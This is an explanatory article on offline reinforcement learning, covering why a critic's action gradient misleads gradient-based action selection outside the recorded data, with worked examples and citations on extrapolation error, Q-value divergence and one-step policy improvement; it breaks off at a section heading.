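# Why learned value functions mislead gradient-based action selection outside their training data

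## How does a learned value function choose an action?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards how to act. Many methods train a neural network to estimate how much reward will follow a given action, then use that estimate to choose actions. When actions are continuous quantities, such as the joint positions of a robot arm, the program usually follows the network's slope, repeatedly changing the action a little in the direction that raises the estimate. This often leads to actions absent from the training data, for which the estimate can be both high and wrong. Researchers have run into this problem when learning from recorded data, improving robot policies that generate movements from noise, and planning with a learned model of the world. A common remedy is a proximal penalty, which lowers an action's score the further it is from the recorded behaviour.

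### The basic terms

At each time step, an agent observes a state s, takes an action a, and receives a numerical reward r and the next state s′. For example, a robot arm might have to push a plug into a socket. The state consists of the joint angles and the camera image, the action is a set of target joint positions, and the reward is 1 when the plug goes in and 0 otherwise. The return is the sum of the rewards from now until the end of the attempt. Most methods discount it, multiplying each reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a success 100 steps away adds about 0.37 to the return. A policy π is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability distribution over actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

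The critic, written Q(s, a), is a learned estimate of the return after the agent takes action a in state s and follows some policy from then on. In a game with five legal moves, the agent can choose using the critic alone, by scoring each move and taking the highest. With continuous actions, a program can evaluate Q at only finitely many points, so it cannot read off where the maximum lies, as Jaeger and Geiger (2023) explain in *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Searching a grid of actions is also impractical, because ten settings for each joint of a seven-joint robot arm already make ten million combinations at every time step.

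The critic learns from records of the form (s, a, r, s′). The behaviour policy is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced these records, such as a human operator, a hand-written controller or an earlier version of the agent. In online learning, the agent acts in its environment while it trains, so it keeps observing the results of its own choices. Off-policy learning means training on records that another policy produced. Many online agents also learn off-policy, because they store old experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the strict case, offline learning, as learning from previously collected data with no further collection, so the agent can't try a different action and see what happens.

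### How the critic and the actor learn

One could train a critic by waiting for the end of each attempt and fitting Q to the return that actually followed. That yields the value of the behaviour policy, and usually one wants the value of a better one. Temporal-difference (TD) learning gets at it through a consistency condition: the value of an action now should equal the reward it earns plus the discounted value of the next action. Park, Li and Levine (2025), in *Flow Q-Learning*, write the loss in its standard form:

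critic loss = average over the data of ( Q(s, a) − r − γ Q̄(s′, a′) )², where the policy π supplies a′ in state s′

Here Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the critic, which keeps the target from changing sharply at every training step. Suppose a recorded movement earned no reward, and Q̄ scores the next state and action at 0.80. With γ = 0.99, the target is 0.792. If the critic scores the recorded movement at 0.70, training pushes that score up towards 0.792. Using the critic's own estimate as a training target is called bootstrapping. Because a′ comes from the policy and not from the data, bootstrapping can feed the critic's errors back into its training.

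The other network is the actor, which is the policy under training. Its loss is simply −Q(s, π(s)): make the critic's score of the policy's own action as high as possible. The way to do so goes back to the deterministic policy gradient theorem, which Silver and colleagues published in 2014. In the notation of *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023), slightly simplified, it reads:

∇θ J = average over states of ∇θ π(s) · ∇a Q(s, a), evaluated at a = π(s)

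J is the expected return and θ stands for the policy's parameters. The action gradient, ∇a Q, is the direction in which a small change in the action raises the score fastest. The factor ∇θ π is how the action changes as each parameter changes. By the chain rule, multiplying the two converts the desired change in the action into a change in the parameters.

In a simple example, the state, action and policy parameter are each a single number. The policy is a = θs, with s = 2 and θ = 0.5, so it takes the action 1. The critic in this state is Q = 3a − a², which gives that action a score of 2. The critic's slope at a = 1 is 3 − 2 = 1, and the action's slope with respect to θ is s = 2. Their product is 2, so a step of size 0.1 moves θ to 0.7, the action to 1.4 and the score to 2.24. The update improves the policy by the critic's estimate, without using any reward.

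The policy gradient theorem uses the policy's true value function, which nobody has. Actor-critic algorithms replace it with a learned estimate, as *An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics* (2025) describes. They also generally average over the states in the data, whereas the theorem averages over the states the policy would visit. The formula stays the same after both substitutions, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it gives the true gradient of the policy's performance.

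### Where the gradient picks the action

Training an actor is the oldest use of the action gradient, and it is still in use. *Simple Flow Gradient* (Tang, He et al., 2026) fine-tunes pretrained robot policies this way. The actor takes a state and random noise and outputs an action, and the chain rule applies as above, with the noise held constant. The critic isn't used after training, but whatever it got right or wrong has already shaped the policy's parameters.

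The gradient can also change the action itself instead of the parameters. In *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) train a policy to imitate the recorded behaviour, train a critic separately, and combine the two only when the robot has to act. The critic's gradient then steers the action towards a higher score while the policy is still generating it. The simplest form of guidance starts with a finished action and repeats a ← a + η ∇a Q(s, a), with a small step size η. Training is more stable because no actor has to keep up with a changing critic, but the critic now takes part in every decision at run time.

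A third use appears in planning. A world model is a learned model that predicts the next state, often in a compressed form, from the current state and action. Li, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, describe planners that combine such a model with a value network. The planner proposes a short sequence of actions, runs the model forward through them, adds up the predicted rewards, and uses the value network to estimate everything after the last step:

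score of a sequence = r₀ + γ r₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹ rᴴ⁻¹ + γᴴ V(final predicted state)

If the model and the value network are both differentiable, the planner can compute the gradient of this score with respect to every action in the sequence and adjust the actions to increase it. Many planners instead sample sequences and keep those that score well, but either way a learned function determines the choice. An actor is trained to maximise an average over many starting states, while a planner optimises actions only for the current state. A single actor network that must serve every state probably cannot fit each local irregularity in the critic very closely, whereas a planner does not have this limitation.

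### Choosing without a gradient

Best-of-N draws N candidate actions from a policy, scores each with the critic, and executes the one with the highest score, so it doesn't use the critic's gradient. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the method into a proposer and a selector, and compares it with picking at random from the same N candidates to isolate the contribution of the critic's ranking. The proposer needs no retraining.

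A major advantage of best-of-N selection is that it can only choose actions that the proposer samples. If the proposer draws some kind of action with probability p, at least one of N draws is of that kind with probability at most Np, so best-of-N cannot pick it more often than that. It never chooses an action that an imitating policy never produces, however highly the critic scores that action. *Value Flows* (2025) similarly treats the procedure as an implicit constraint towards the cloned policy.

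The method has two drawbacks. Every decision takes N evaluations of the policy and the critic, which Zhou and colleagues consider prohibitive when actions have many dimensions, because good actions become rare among random draws. The gains can also shrink in training schemes that improve a policy by selecting among its own samples. *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (2026) observes that as the policy narrows, its candidates become more alike, and the best of them is barely better than a typical one.

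Best-of-N selection uses no gradient, but a bad scorer can still make it do worse. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) tested it on two robot tasks, opening a drawer and sliding a plate, with noisy copies of a cloned action as candidates. A single noisy action earned a return of 755 on the drawer and 878 on the plate. Choosing among 16 candidates with a scorer trained on 500 comparisons lowered the returns to 530 and 375. A scorer trained on 2,000 comparisons beat the single action at every N. The harm from a weak scorer is limited here because the candidates stay close to the cloned action.

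### Flow policies and action chunks

Suppose the arm has to reach around a mug, and the demonstrators went left about half the time and right the other half. A classic policy outputs a bell curve over actions, which has only one peak. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) notes that such a policy tends to average the two options, which here would drive the arm into the mug. A flow policy avoids this by turning random noise into an action over several small steps. Each training example combines a noise vector x₀, a recorded action x₁ and a time t between 0 and 1 to give the point (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁ on the straight line between x₀ and x₁. A network learns to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀ from that point, the time and the state. To act, the policy starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted velocity, in ten steps by default in Flow Q-Learning. Some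 noise vectors lead to a movement to the left and others to a movement to the right. The actor update then has to apply the chain rule back through all the steps, which Park and colleagues found unstable and computationally demanding. Their own method trains a separate policy that goes from noise to action in one step.

An action chunk is a block of consecutive actions that the policy chooses as one. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware (2023)* trained a two-armed robot to predict a sequence of target joint positions for both arms from its cameras and joint readings. Li and colleagues brought the idea to TD learning. Their policy chooses h actions and executes them all without using new observations, and their critic scores the entire block. The TD target is then the h rewards earned plus γʰ times the critic's estimate h steps later, so value information travels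 h steps per update. Mismatched actions don't bias the estimate, because the critic's input is the same block that earned those rewards. But chunking makes each action larger. Seven joint commands over five time steps make a single action of 35 numbers, so best-of-N has to search a far larger space by random sampling, and a gradient has many more directions in which it can be wrong.

### The benchmarks

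Two collections of tasks recur in this literature. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) pairs fixed datasets with simulators for testing. Its tasks include mazes, legged locomotion, a robot hand and a kitchen arm, and its data come from planners, partly trained agents and human demonstrators. Park and colleagues described its standard tasks as saturated in 2025, though *Minari* (2026), a shared library of datasets, still hosts 31 datasets under the D4RL name. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) contains 85 harder datasets across eight types of environment. It is designed for agents that must reach any goal on request, and each task has five test goals. Studies of ordinary reward-maximizing agents use its single-task versions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) lists a standard set of 50 of these, from five locomotion and five manipulation environments.

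### The mismatch

The critic's loss trains Q(s, a) at recorded actions. The actor's update uses the slope of Q with respect to the action at π(s), the action the policy currently chooses. Test-time guidance and gradient-based planning also use this slope at actions they generate. No term in the loss compares the slope with a target. *RetraQ* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tests its method on a robot inserting a plug, explains that an ordinary recording contains one action per state, so it holds little information about how a slightly different action would have fared, which is what the action gradient has to express. For example, the log may show that the plug went in when the gripper moved two millimetres to the left, but not what would have happened if it had moved three.

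This may be tolerable near the recorded actions, because similar states in the data often come with slightly different actions, which together partly constrain the critic's slope. The behaviour policy's support in a state is the set of actions it takes there with non-negligible probability, and an action it never or almost never takes is out-of-distribution. Each gradient step can move the chosen action further from the support. This movement is called drift, and offline training collects no new outcomes that could correct the critic's score for the actions it reaches.

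## Why can a critic be accurate on its data and still point the wrong way?

Some of a critic's errors come from bootstrapping, but others would remain without it. Even a function fitted once to the exact return of every recorded action could match those returns very closely and still have a slope that leads to bad actions.

### One state and three recorded actions

Suppose a task has one state and a single action a between 0 and 1, whose true value is a − a². The best action is 0.5, worth 0.25. The behaviour policy only ever took the actions 0, 0.1 and 0.2, which are worth 0, 0.09 and 0.16. The least-squares line for these three points is Q = 0.0033 + 0.8a. It is 0.0067 too low at the middle point and 0.0033 too high at the other two, so by training loss it is a very good critic.

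Suppose gradient ascent starts in the middle of the data, at a = 0.1, with a step size of 0.1. The line's slope is 0.8 everywhere, so each step adds 0.08 to the action.

| Steps taken | Action | Critic's estimate | True value | True slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.09 | −0.8 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 | −1 |

For the first five steps, following the critic raises the true value, and the action reaches the true optimum, which lies well outside the data. After that, every step lowers the true value while the estimate keeps rising at the same rate. After ten steps, the action's true value is exactly what it was at the start. The ascent stops at a = 1 only because that is the upper limit on the action.

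No one could have detected this from the three records. If the true value had been 0.8a, the recorded returns would have been 0, 0.08 and 0.16, almost the same numbers, and a = 1 would have been the best action.

### A small value error does not limit the slope error

The critic in the example had about the right slope near the data, but a more flexible critic can get the slope wrong even at the recorded actions. Adding a ripple of 0.01 sin(500a) to any critic changes its values by at most 0.01, but it changes the slope by 5 cos(500a), which can be as much as 5. The true slopes in the example only range from −1 to 1. The ripple's height sets the maximum value error, while its height times its frequency sets the maximum slope error, so a critic with a tiny value error can have a slope error of any size.

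Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *ABI*, use a similar construction to show that this can happen even when the data cover the whole range of actions. In their example, the true value is −a for actions a between −1 and 1, and the critic is −a + ε sin(ka). The critic's error never exceeds ε, and for suitable k it is zero at −1, 0 and 1. When k exceeds 1/ε, the critic slopes upwards at 0, where the true value is falling. With ε = 0.01 and k about 503, the critic's slope there is roughly +4, while the true slope is −1.

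Smoothness rules this out. Suppose the value error is at most ε everywhere in a region around an action, and the slope of the error changes by at most L per unit of distance. Yao and colleagues prove that then

slope error ≤ √(2Lε)

as long as the region extends at least √(2ε/L) in every direction. The reason is that a steep error which can bend only slowly would grow past ε within a short distance. With ε = 0.01 and L = 1, the slope error is at most 0.14. The ripple above has L = 2,500, which puts the limit at about 7 and leaves room for its slope error of 5. A small training loss guarantees neither condition, since it concerns the recorded actions and not the region around them, and it doesn't measure smoothness.

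A critic's slope can be quite wrong and still be useful. Yao and colleagues also show that a step of length ℓ along the critic's gradient raises the true value if the critic's slope g is larger than its slope error η and ℓ is below 2(g − η)/K, where K limits how fast the true slope changes. In the one-state example, K is 2. At a = 0.4 the critic's slope is 0.8 and the error is 0.6, so any step shorter than 0.2 helps. This limit is exact, because the actions 0.4 and 0.6 have the same true value. At a = 0.5 the error has grown to 0.8, which equals the critic's slope, so no step is safe.

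The true value can only change so quickly with the action, at least when rewards are smooth. In *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Penalty and Constraint Relaxation*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2022) prove that the norm of the true value's action gradient is at most √N · R/(1 − γc). N is the number of action coordinates, R is the steepest slope of the reward, and c, which must be below 1, limits how strongly one action affects the policy's next one. For seven joints, R = 1, c = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 5.2, so a steeper critic must be wrong. The researchers studied this because offline training had collapsed on datasets that mixed expert and random behaviour. In those runs, out-of-distribution actions coincided with extremely steep slopes and overestimated values. The runs also used bootstrapping, so they don't show that the slopes alone caused the collapse.

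Many robot tasks don't have smooth rewards. In *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, Na and Lee (2026) trained a critic on a task with one state and an action between −1 and 1. The reward was 1 in a narrow interval around 0.5 and 0 elsewhere. The learned critic varied irregularly across the action range, and its slopes were noisy. The true value is flat almost everywhere, and its slope is undefined at the two edges of the interval, so even a perfect critic would give the actor no direction to move in at nearly every action. Inserting a plug, with a reward of 1 for success, is a somewhat similar task.

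### Directions in which the data never vary

Real actions have many coordinates, but recorded actions often vary in only a few ways. Liu and colleagues picture the recorded actions in a given state as a thin surface inside the full action space. Two critics that agree everywhere on this surface have the same slope along it, but their slopes away from it can differ arbitrarily. In their example, actions have two coordinates, u and v, and the data lie only where v = 0. The critics u + 0.75v and u − 0.75v are identical on the data, but gradient ascent increases v on the first and decreases it on the second.

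Suppose the true value is u − 5v², so that moving away from v = 0 in either direction lowers it. Starting from zero, ten gradient ascent steps of size 0.1 on the first critic lead to u = 1 and v = 0.75, where the critic's estimate is 1.56 but the true value is −1.81. Ascent that ignored v would have reached u = 1 and v = 0, where the true value is 1. A better fit can't prevent this error, because both critics already fit the data perfectly.

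Yao and colleagues prove a general version for datasets with a single recorded action in each state. For any vector, a flexible enough critic can be altered to add that vector to its slope at every recorded action without changing any term of the training loss. Its estimate at any unrecorded action can likewise be shifted by any finite amount. The result also holds for bootstrapped training if the next action in the target comes from the data, so it applies to in-sample critics, which train only on recorded actions. If the data fill a small region all around an action, the values do determine the slope there.

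The critic's slope in directions missing from the data depends on the network's architecture, its initial weights and what it learned from similar states. The resulting slope is a guess, though it may be a sensible one. If an action chunk has 35 numbers but the demonstrations vary in only five independent ways, the slope in the other thirty directions is a guess. Liu and colleagues point out that knowing the surface the demonstrated actions lie on doesn't fully solve the problem, because the surface can be curved. For example, a straight step along the tangent to a circle ends outside the circle.

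### Straight lines beyond the data

The critic in the one-state example was a straight line by choice, but neural networks often become linear outside their data on their own. Many use the ReLU function, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the network is made up of linear pieces. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves that along any direction from the origin, the output of a two-layer ReLU network approaches a straight line, and that the gap in slope shrinks in proportion to 1/distance. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and infinitesimally small training steps. In the paper's experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the predictions began to straighten almost as soon as the data ended, and a linear fit to the predictions outside the data always had an R² above 0.99.

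So these networks extrapolate well only if the true function is nearly linear along those directions. Xu and colleagues found that the networks failed on quadratic functions, which include a − a². The networks handled linear functions well when the training data covered all directions, but much less well when one input was constant throughout the data, as it would be if a robot's operator always held the wrist level. Networks with other activation functions extrapolate differently. Those with the S-shaped tanh function, for instance, did well when the target was also a tanh function and poorly otherwise.

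A linear critic's slope does not fade as the action moves away from the data, so gradient ascent continues until each coordinate reaches a limit. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) measured how far this goes on four D4RL datasets. Critics were trained using only recorded actions, even in the bootstrapped targets, and a policy was then trained to maximise each critic with nothing holding it near the data. For a one-legged hopping robot, the average length of the action vectors, as a fraction of the greatest possible length, was 0.62 in the data and 0.95 for the policy. In the other three datasets, a robot hand and two mazes, it rose from between 0.81 and 0.84 to 0.98 or 0.99.

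The same experiment tried layer normalisation, which bounds the critic's output by rescaling the signals inside the network. It made almost no difference to where the actions ended up, with the hopper's figure at 0.94. A bounded critic can still rise all the way to the edge of the action range. Some tasks call for full force, so an action at its limit is not necessarily bad, and these figures do not include returns. But they fit linear extrapolation closely. If the critic slopes upwards beyond the data in even one joint out of seven, gradient ascent drives that joint to its limit.

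### Optimisation finds the overestimates

These errors do more harm than they would if the agent ran into them at random, because gradient ascent moves towards high estimates. An estimate can be high because the action is good or because the error is large and positive. Ascent follows the critic's slope, which is the true slope plus the slope of the error. As the action approaches a true optimum, the true slope shrinks to zero and most of what remains is error, so the gradient becomes less reliable even if the critic's error stays the same. In the one-state example, the entire slope of 0.8 at a = 0.5 is error.

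This is closely related to adversarial examples in image recognition, where someone follows a classifier's gradient to find a tiny change to an image that makes the classifier label it wrongly. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) makes this connection for the general problem of maximising a function learned from a fixed set of examples. It deliberately runs several steps of gradient ascent from training inputs to generate inputs whose learned value is likely to be wrongly high, and it calls these inputs adversarial. An agent uses the same procedure to improve its actions. An attacker usually keeps the change small so that a person won't notice it, but ascent on a critic has no such restriction unless the designer adds one. In the one-state example, the error grew from less than 0.01 to 0.80 on the way to the limit.

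Slope errors cause larger overestimates when the action has more coordinates. If the critic's slope is off by 0.1 in each of 35 coordinates, a step of length 1 in the direction of the error raises the overestimate by 0.1 × √35, or about 0.59, while moving each coordinate by just 0.17. A random step of the same length would not change the overestimate on average.

Selecting actions without gradients produces a milder form of this bias. If 100 candidate actions are all truly worth 0.5, and the critic's errors are independent with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score will be about 0.75. So a critic that is right on average still overestimates the selected action.

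### From slope errors to a worse policy

An actor turns action gradients into changes of its parameters, so errors in the slope pass into the policy. D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020), in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, worked out a limit on the damage. In the notation used so far, their result is:

error of the policy gradient ≤ M/(1 − γ) × average over states of ‖∇a Qπ(s, a) − ∇a Q(s, a)‖, evaluated at a = π(s)

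Qπ is the policy's true value function, Q is the critic, and M limits how much a change in the policy's parameters can change its action. The proof is to subtract the estimated policy gradient from the true one. Both multiply ∇θ π by an action gradient, which comes from Qπ in the true gradient and from Q in the estimate. The difference is therefore the slope error times ∇θ π, and M bounds the size of ∇θ π.

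The actor's update depends on the critic's gradient with respect to the action, so a small value error does not guarantee a correct update. A critic that is too high by 100 for every state and action gives exactly the right update, while one that is within 0.01 everywhere can give an update in the opposite direction. The factor 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99, multiplies both the gradient error and the true gradient, so it does not increase the relative error.

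The result assumes a deterministic, differentiable policy and the smoothness conditions of the deterministic policy gradient theorem. A reward that jumps from 0 to 1 violates those smoothness conditions. The result also averages over the states the current policy visits and uses the slopes at that policy's own actions, and offline data may contain few of those states or actions. Because the result is an upper limit, a large slope error makes a bad update possible but not certain.

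D'Oro and Jaśkowski then tested whether ordinary TD training gets the critic's action gradient right anyway. On a simulated pendulum whose dynamics they could differentiate exactly, they froze a randomly initialised actor, trained only its critic, and compared the critic's action gradient with the true one on new trajectories. The critic with ordinary TD training failed completely to predict the true gradient. Their own method, MAGE, trains the critic to make the derivative of the TD error with respect to the action small, normally computing that derivative through a learned model of the dynamics. Its gradient estimates improved steadily.

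Better slopes also meant faster learning on a set of simulated control tasks. Over the first 100,000 steps of experience, MAGE learned at least as fast as three baselines on every task. The cleanest comparison is with the baseline that differed from MAGE only in using the ordinary TD loss. In much longer runs on a simulated cheetah, MAGE reached a best average return of 9,661, against 8,373 for that baseline. Each method had five trials, with standard deviations of about 2,800 and 1,900 respectively, so the gap is weak evidence that MAGE performs better in the long run.

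When D'Oro and Jaśkowski trained a critic on the pendulum to match only the slope, removing the ordinary TD error from the loss, its slope quickly fell to near zero for every state and action. They could not explain why. They were also surprised that agents with ordinary TD training learn reasonably good policies, given how far their gradients are from the true ones. This is hard to explain if inaccurate slopes are the only cause of failure. Part of the answer may be that those agents kept collecting new data while they trained, which made it possible to correct bad updates.

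A critic trained on a fixed dataset gets no new data to correct its errors, and a low training loss can be misleading. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels*, Cetin, Ball and colleagues (2022) recorded 15,000 steps of a simulated cheetah acting at random, with camera images as the observations. They trained a critic on the recordings until it converged, and only then trained an actor against it. The critic trained on the original images reached a TD loss of 0.0021, and its actor earned a return of 9. A critic trained on randomly shifted copies of the images had a loss ten times as high, 0.021, but its actor earned 87. The best recorded trajectory had earned 11.

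In that case, the critic's values were poor as well as its slopes. The TD loss compares the critic with its own bootstrapped targets rather than with actual returns, which the low-loss critic tracked less well. Its estimates had also become much less sensitive to the action, which leaves an actor with little gradient to follow.

### Newer work on learning the slope

Recent work extends the idea of training the slope directly. Schramm, Perrin-Gilbert and Carpentier (2025), in *First-order Sobolev Reinforcement Learning*, propose training the critic to match the TD target's value and its derivatives with respect to the state and action. Debes and Tuytelaars (2026), in *Distributional Value Gradients for Stochastic Environments*, argue that MAGE struggles in noisy environments because the same action leads to different slopes on different occasions. Their critic learns a joint distribution over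 returns and slopes. They also generalise the limit from D'Oro and Jaśkowski, replacing the difference between two slopes with a distance between two distributions of slopes.

A slope target contains the slope at the next state, multiplied by how strongly the dynamics respond to the action. If that response is strong, errors in the slope can grow from one step to the next. Debes and Tuytelaars prove that training settles on a single solution when γκ is below 1, where γ is the discount factor and κ measures how sensitive the dynamics and the policy are. They conclude that when the physics is very sensitive, the only remedy is to reduce γ, which makes the agent more short-sighted. Contact between a plug and the rim of a socket is probably such a case, since a millimetre can decide whether the plug goes in.

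All of these methods need derivatives of the dynamics, usually from a learned model. Online, the agent can try its new actions and use the results to improve the model where needed. Offline, the model trains on the same recordings as the critic. If the operator always held the wrist level, the recordings don't show what tilting it would do, so the model's derivative in that direction is also a guess.

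## How do errors grow when the critic learns from actions the data lack?

Bootstrapping adds to the errors described so far, because the critic's estimate for an unrecorded action becomes part of the training target for a recorded one. Errors then spread to the values of actions the data cover.

### The loop

Suppose the log shows the robot arm moving a plug towards its socket, for a reward of 0. The target for that movement depends on the value of the next action, which training takes from the actor, not from the log. The actor chooses a harder push than the operator ever made. The push's true value is 0.5, but the critic extrapolates upwards from gentler pushes and scores it at 0.9. The target for the recorded movement becomes 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 instead of 0.495, and training raises the movement's score towards that target. A network can rarely change its output at just one point, so the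 update tends to raise the scores of similar actions too, including the hard push. The actor then follows the critic's slope towards still harder pushes, and the next target uses an action even further from the data.

An online agent would try the hard push, see the plug jam, and train on the result, but nothing in a fixed dataset corrects the 0.9.

Small errors add up over many backups, as updates towards bootstrapped targets are known. If every backup adds an overestimate of 0.1, the error e at a recorded action follows e ← 0.1 + 0.99e. It is 0.1 after one backup, 0.96 after ten and 6.3 after a hundred, and it levels off at 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. When success earns a single reward of 1, no true return can exceed 1. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, give the general form:

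error after round k at (s, a) ≤ new error in round k + γ × largest average error after round k − 1 over the actions at s′

This is an upper limit, and errors of mixed sign would partly cancel if the next action were random. The actor removes much of that cancellation by selecting actions with high scores.

### Early experiments on fixed data

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, gave the name extrapolation error to unrealistic value estimates for state-action pairs that the data lack. They tested it with DDPG, a standard actor-critic method that follows the action gradient, on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. One DDPG agent collected the data, and a second learned from them without acting.

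For the first dataset, the collecting agent trained for a million steps with a lot of random noise added to its actions, which gave varied data. A second agent trained on this data still did significantly worse than the first, and its value estimates were highly unstable. In another test, with less noise, both agents trained at the same time on identical data, but only the first agent chose the actions in that data. The second agent did worse in every trial and its values diverged, while the first agent's values stayed stable, even though both used the same algorithm.

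The last dataset held a million steps from a fully trained expert. The second agent quickly learned to take actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. Expert data contain few mistakes, so the critic has little evidence to lower its estimates for bad actions.

Further tests support this explanation. Fujimoto and colleagues built a method that samples actions from a model of the data and lets a second network shift each one by a limited amount. On the expert data, raising that limit lowered performance and made the values less stable. DDPG did learn from 5,000 random steps on two toy tasks, a pendulum and a two-joint arm, where random actions cover most of what an actor could choose. Kumar and colleagues saw the same contrast on larger tasks. Standard actor-critic training often did well on random data, but with expert data for a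 simulated cheetah it earned negative returns while its value estimates were enormous. More data did not help, which is evidence against ordinary overfitting. Kumar and colleagues' remedy keeps the actor within the support of the data.

The feedback loop doesn't depend on the action gradient. In Atari games, where an agent can estimate the value of every action, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that existing methods trained on one policy's recorded play did worse than that policy. The methods with the best scores also had stable value estimates.

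### When the values grow without limit

If each backup adds a constant error of 0.1, the total error levels off at 10, but if the added error grows with the critic's estimate, the total may never level off. Suppose a critic estimates Q = wa, where a is the action and w is the only parameter. The data contain a single record, with action 0.5, and the policy takes the largest allowed action, 1, in the next state. All rewards are zero, so the correct w is 0.

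The critic's estimate for the record is 0.5w and its target is 0.99w. The update adds η × (target − estimate) × a to w. With η = 0.1 and a = 0.5, this multiplies w by 1.0245, so any positive starting value doubles about every 29 updates. Raising the critic's estimate at action 0.5 raises it twice as much at action 1, so the target rises faster than the estimate. If the policy had repeated the recorded action, the target would have been 0.495w and w would have shrunk slowly towards zero.

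Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, call this process self-excitation and give a test for it in neural networks. They measure how strongly an update at one input changes the output at another, a quantity known as the neural tangent kernel, K. The test uses the matrix

A = γ K(next state and policy's action, recorded pairs) − K(recorded pairs, recorded pairs)

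If A has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, the values diverge. In the one-parameter example, K is the product of the two actions, so A = 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.245. If the target used the recorded action, A would be −0.0025.

In their experiments on D4RL, a positive largest eigenvalue coincided with divergence across a range of discount factors. For a two-layer network trained with plain gradient descent, the theory implies that the inverse of the value estimate falls linearly during training. They fitted a line to steps 450 to 500 and predicted that the estimate would become infinite at step 605, which is when training collapsed. With the more common Adam optimiser, the estimates of a three-layer network grew with the cube of the number of steps.

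Yue and colleagues also saw the policy's actions move to the edge of the allowed range, as linear extrapolation would suggest. In an ordinary two-layer network, a small change to the output near the origin came with a change about 4.5 times as large at a distant point. Using layer normalisation to weaken this link prevented divergence in their tests.

The theory leaves out Q̄, the slowly updated copy of the critic that most methods use to compute targets. In the one-parameter example, a frozen copy would only delay the growth, because w would still rise to 1.98 times the copy's value before each refresh. The theory also assumes that the policy's actions eventually settle. They did settle in the experiments, but the researchers could not fully explain why.

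Divergence is more likely when trajectories are missing steps, because in a complete trajectory the action taken at the next state is also recorded and has its own training target. When Yue and colleagues kept a random 1% of the steps in D4RL's locomotion datasets, values diverged in every offline method they tested, including methods that constrained the policy or trained the critic to be pessimistic.

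### Improving the policy only once

The simplest way to break the loop is to avoid evaluating the improved policy. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) trained a critic to estimate the value of the behaviour policy, then improved the policy only once using that critic. They compared this with a version that repeated both stages several times, each to convergence, and with the usual actor-critic scheme, which alternates single updates of the critic and the policy. All three methods penalised distance from a cloned behaviour policy, and each had six possible settings. A D4RL score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. "Medium" data come from a partly trained agent.

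| Dataset | One step | Several full rounds | Alternating updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| Walker, medium | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Cheetah, medium | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Cheetah, medium and expert | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| Cheetah, random | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |

Brandfonbrener and colleagues explain this by treating the critic's errors as extra rewards. Let ε(s, a) be the amount by which the critic misses its consistency condition at a state and action. If this error is the same for every policy, then

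estimated value of π = true value of π + expected sum of γᵗ ε(sₜ, aₜ) along π's path

Maximising the left side favours policies that reach states and actions where ε is positive. The policy can reach more of them after each round of improvement, and the errors are probably largest where data are scarce. An ε of 0.1 everywhere adds 10, as before.

To check this, they trained new critics from scratch on separately recorded data. The new critics' squared error still grew as the policy moved away from the behaviour policy, but they didn't show the same overestimation. So distance from the data makes a policy harder to evaluate, while repeated optimisation against the same errors pushes the estimate upwards. They also tested a small grid world with one good state and many bad ones. Rewards in the bad states averaged −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, so a bad state that appears once in the data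 has a 31% chance of showing a positive reward. The first improved policy did best in this grid world, and later rounds spread the false rewards across the grid.

More rounds also spread true rewards further, which probably explains why they did better on random data, where actions are well covered. In mixtures of random and medium data for the cheetah, surprisingly little medium data was enough for the single step to do better.

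One policy can also supply the targets while another acts. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, trained a chain of four actors. The first stayed near the recorded actions and supplied the targets, and each later actor could move a little away from the one before it. Over a middle range of settings, the last actor averaged 79.9 on nine D4RL datasets, against 41.9 for a single actor allowed the same total movement. The first actor scored only about 9 points below the last, so much of the gain came from keeping it close to the data. The experiment doesn't show how much of that gain came from better targets, since a cautious actor may also be a safer policy.

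### Training only on recorded actions

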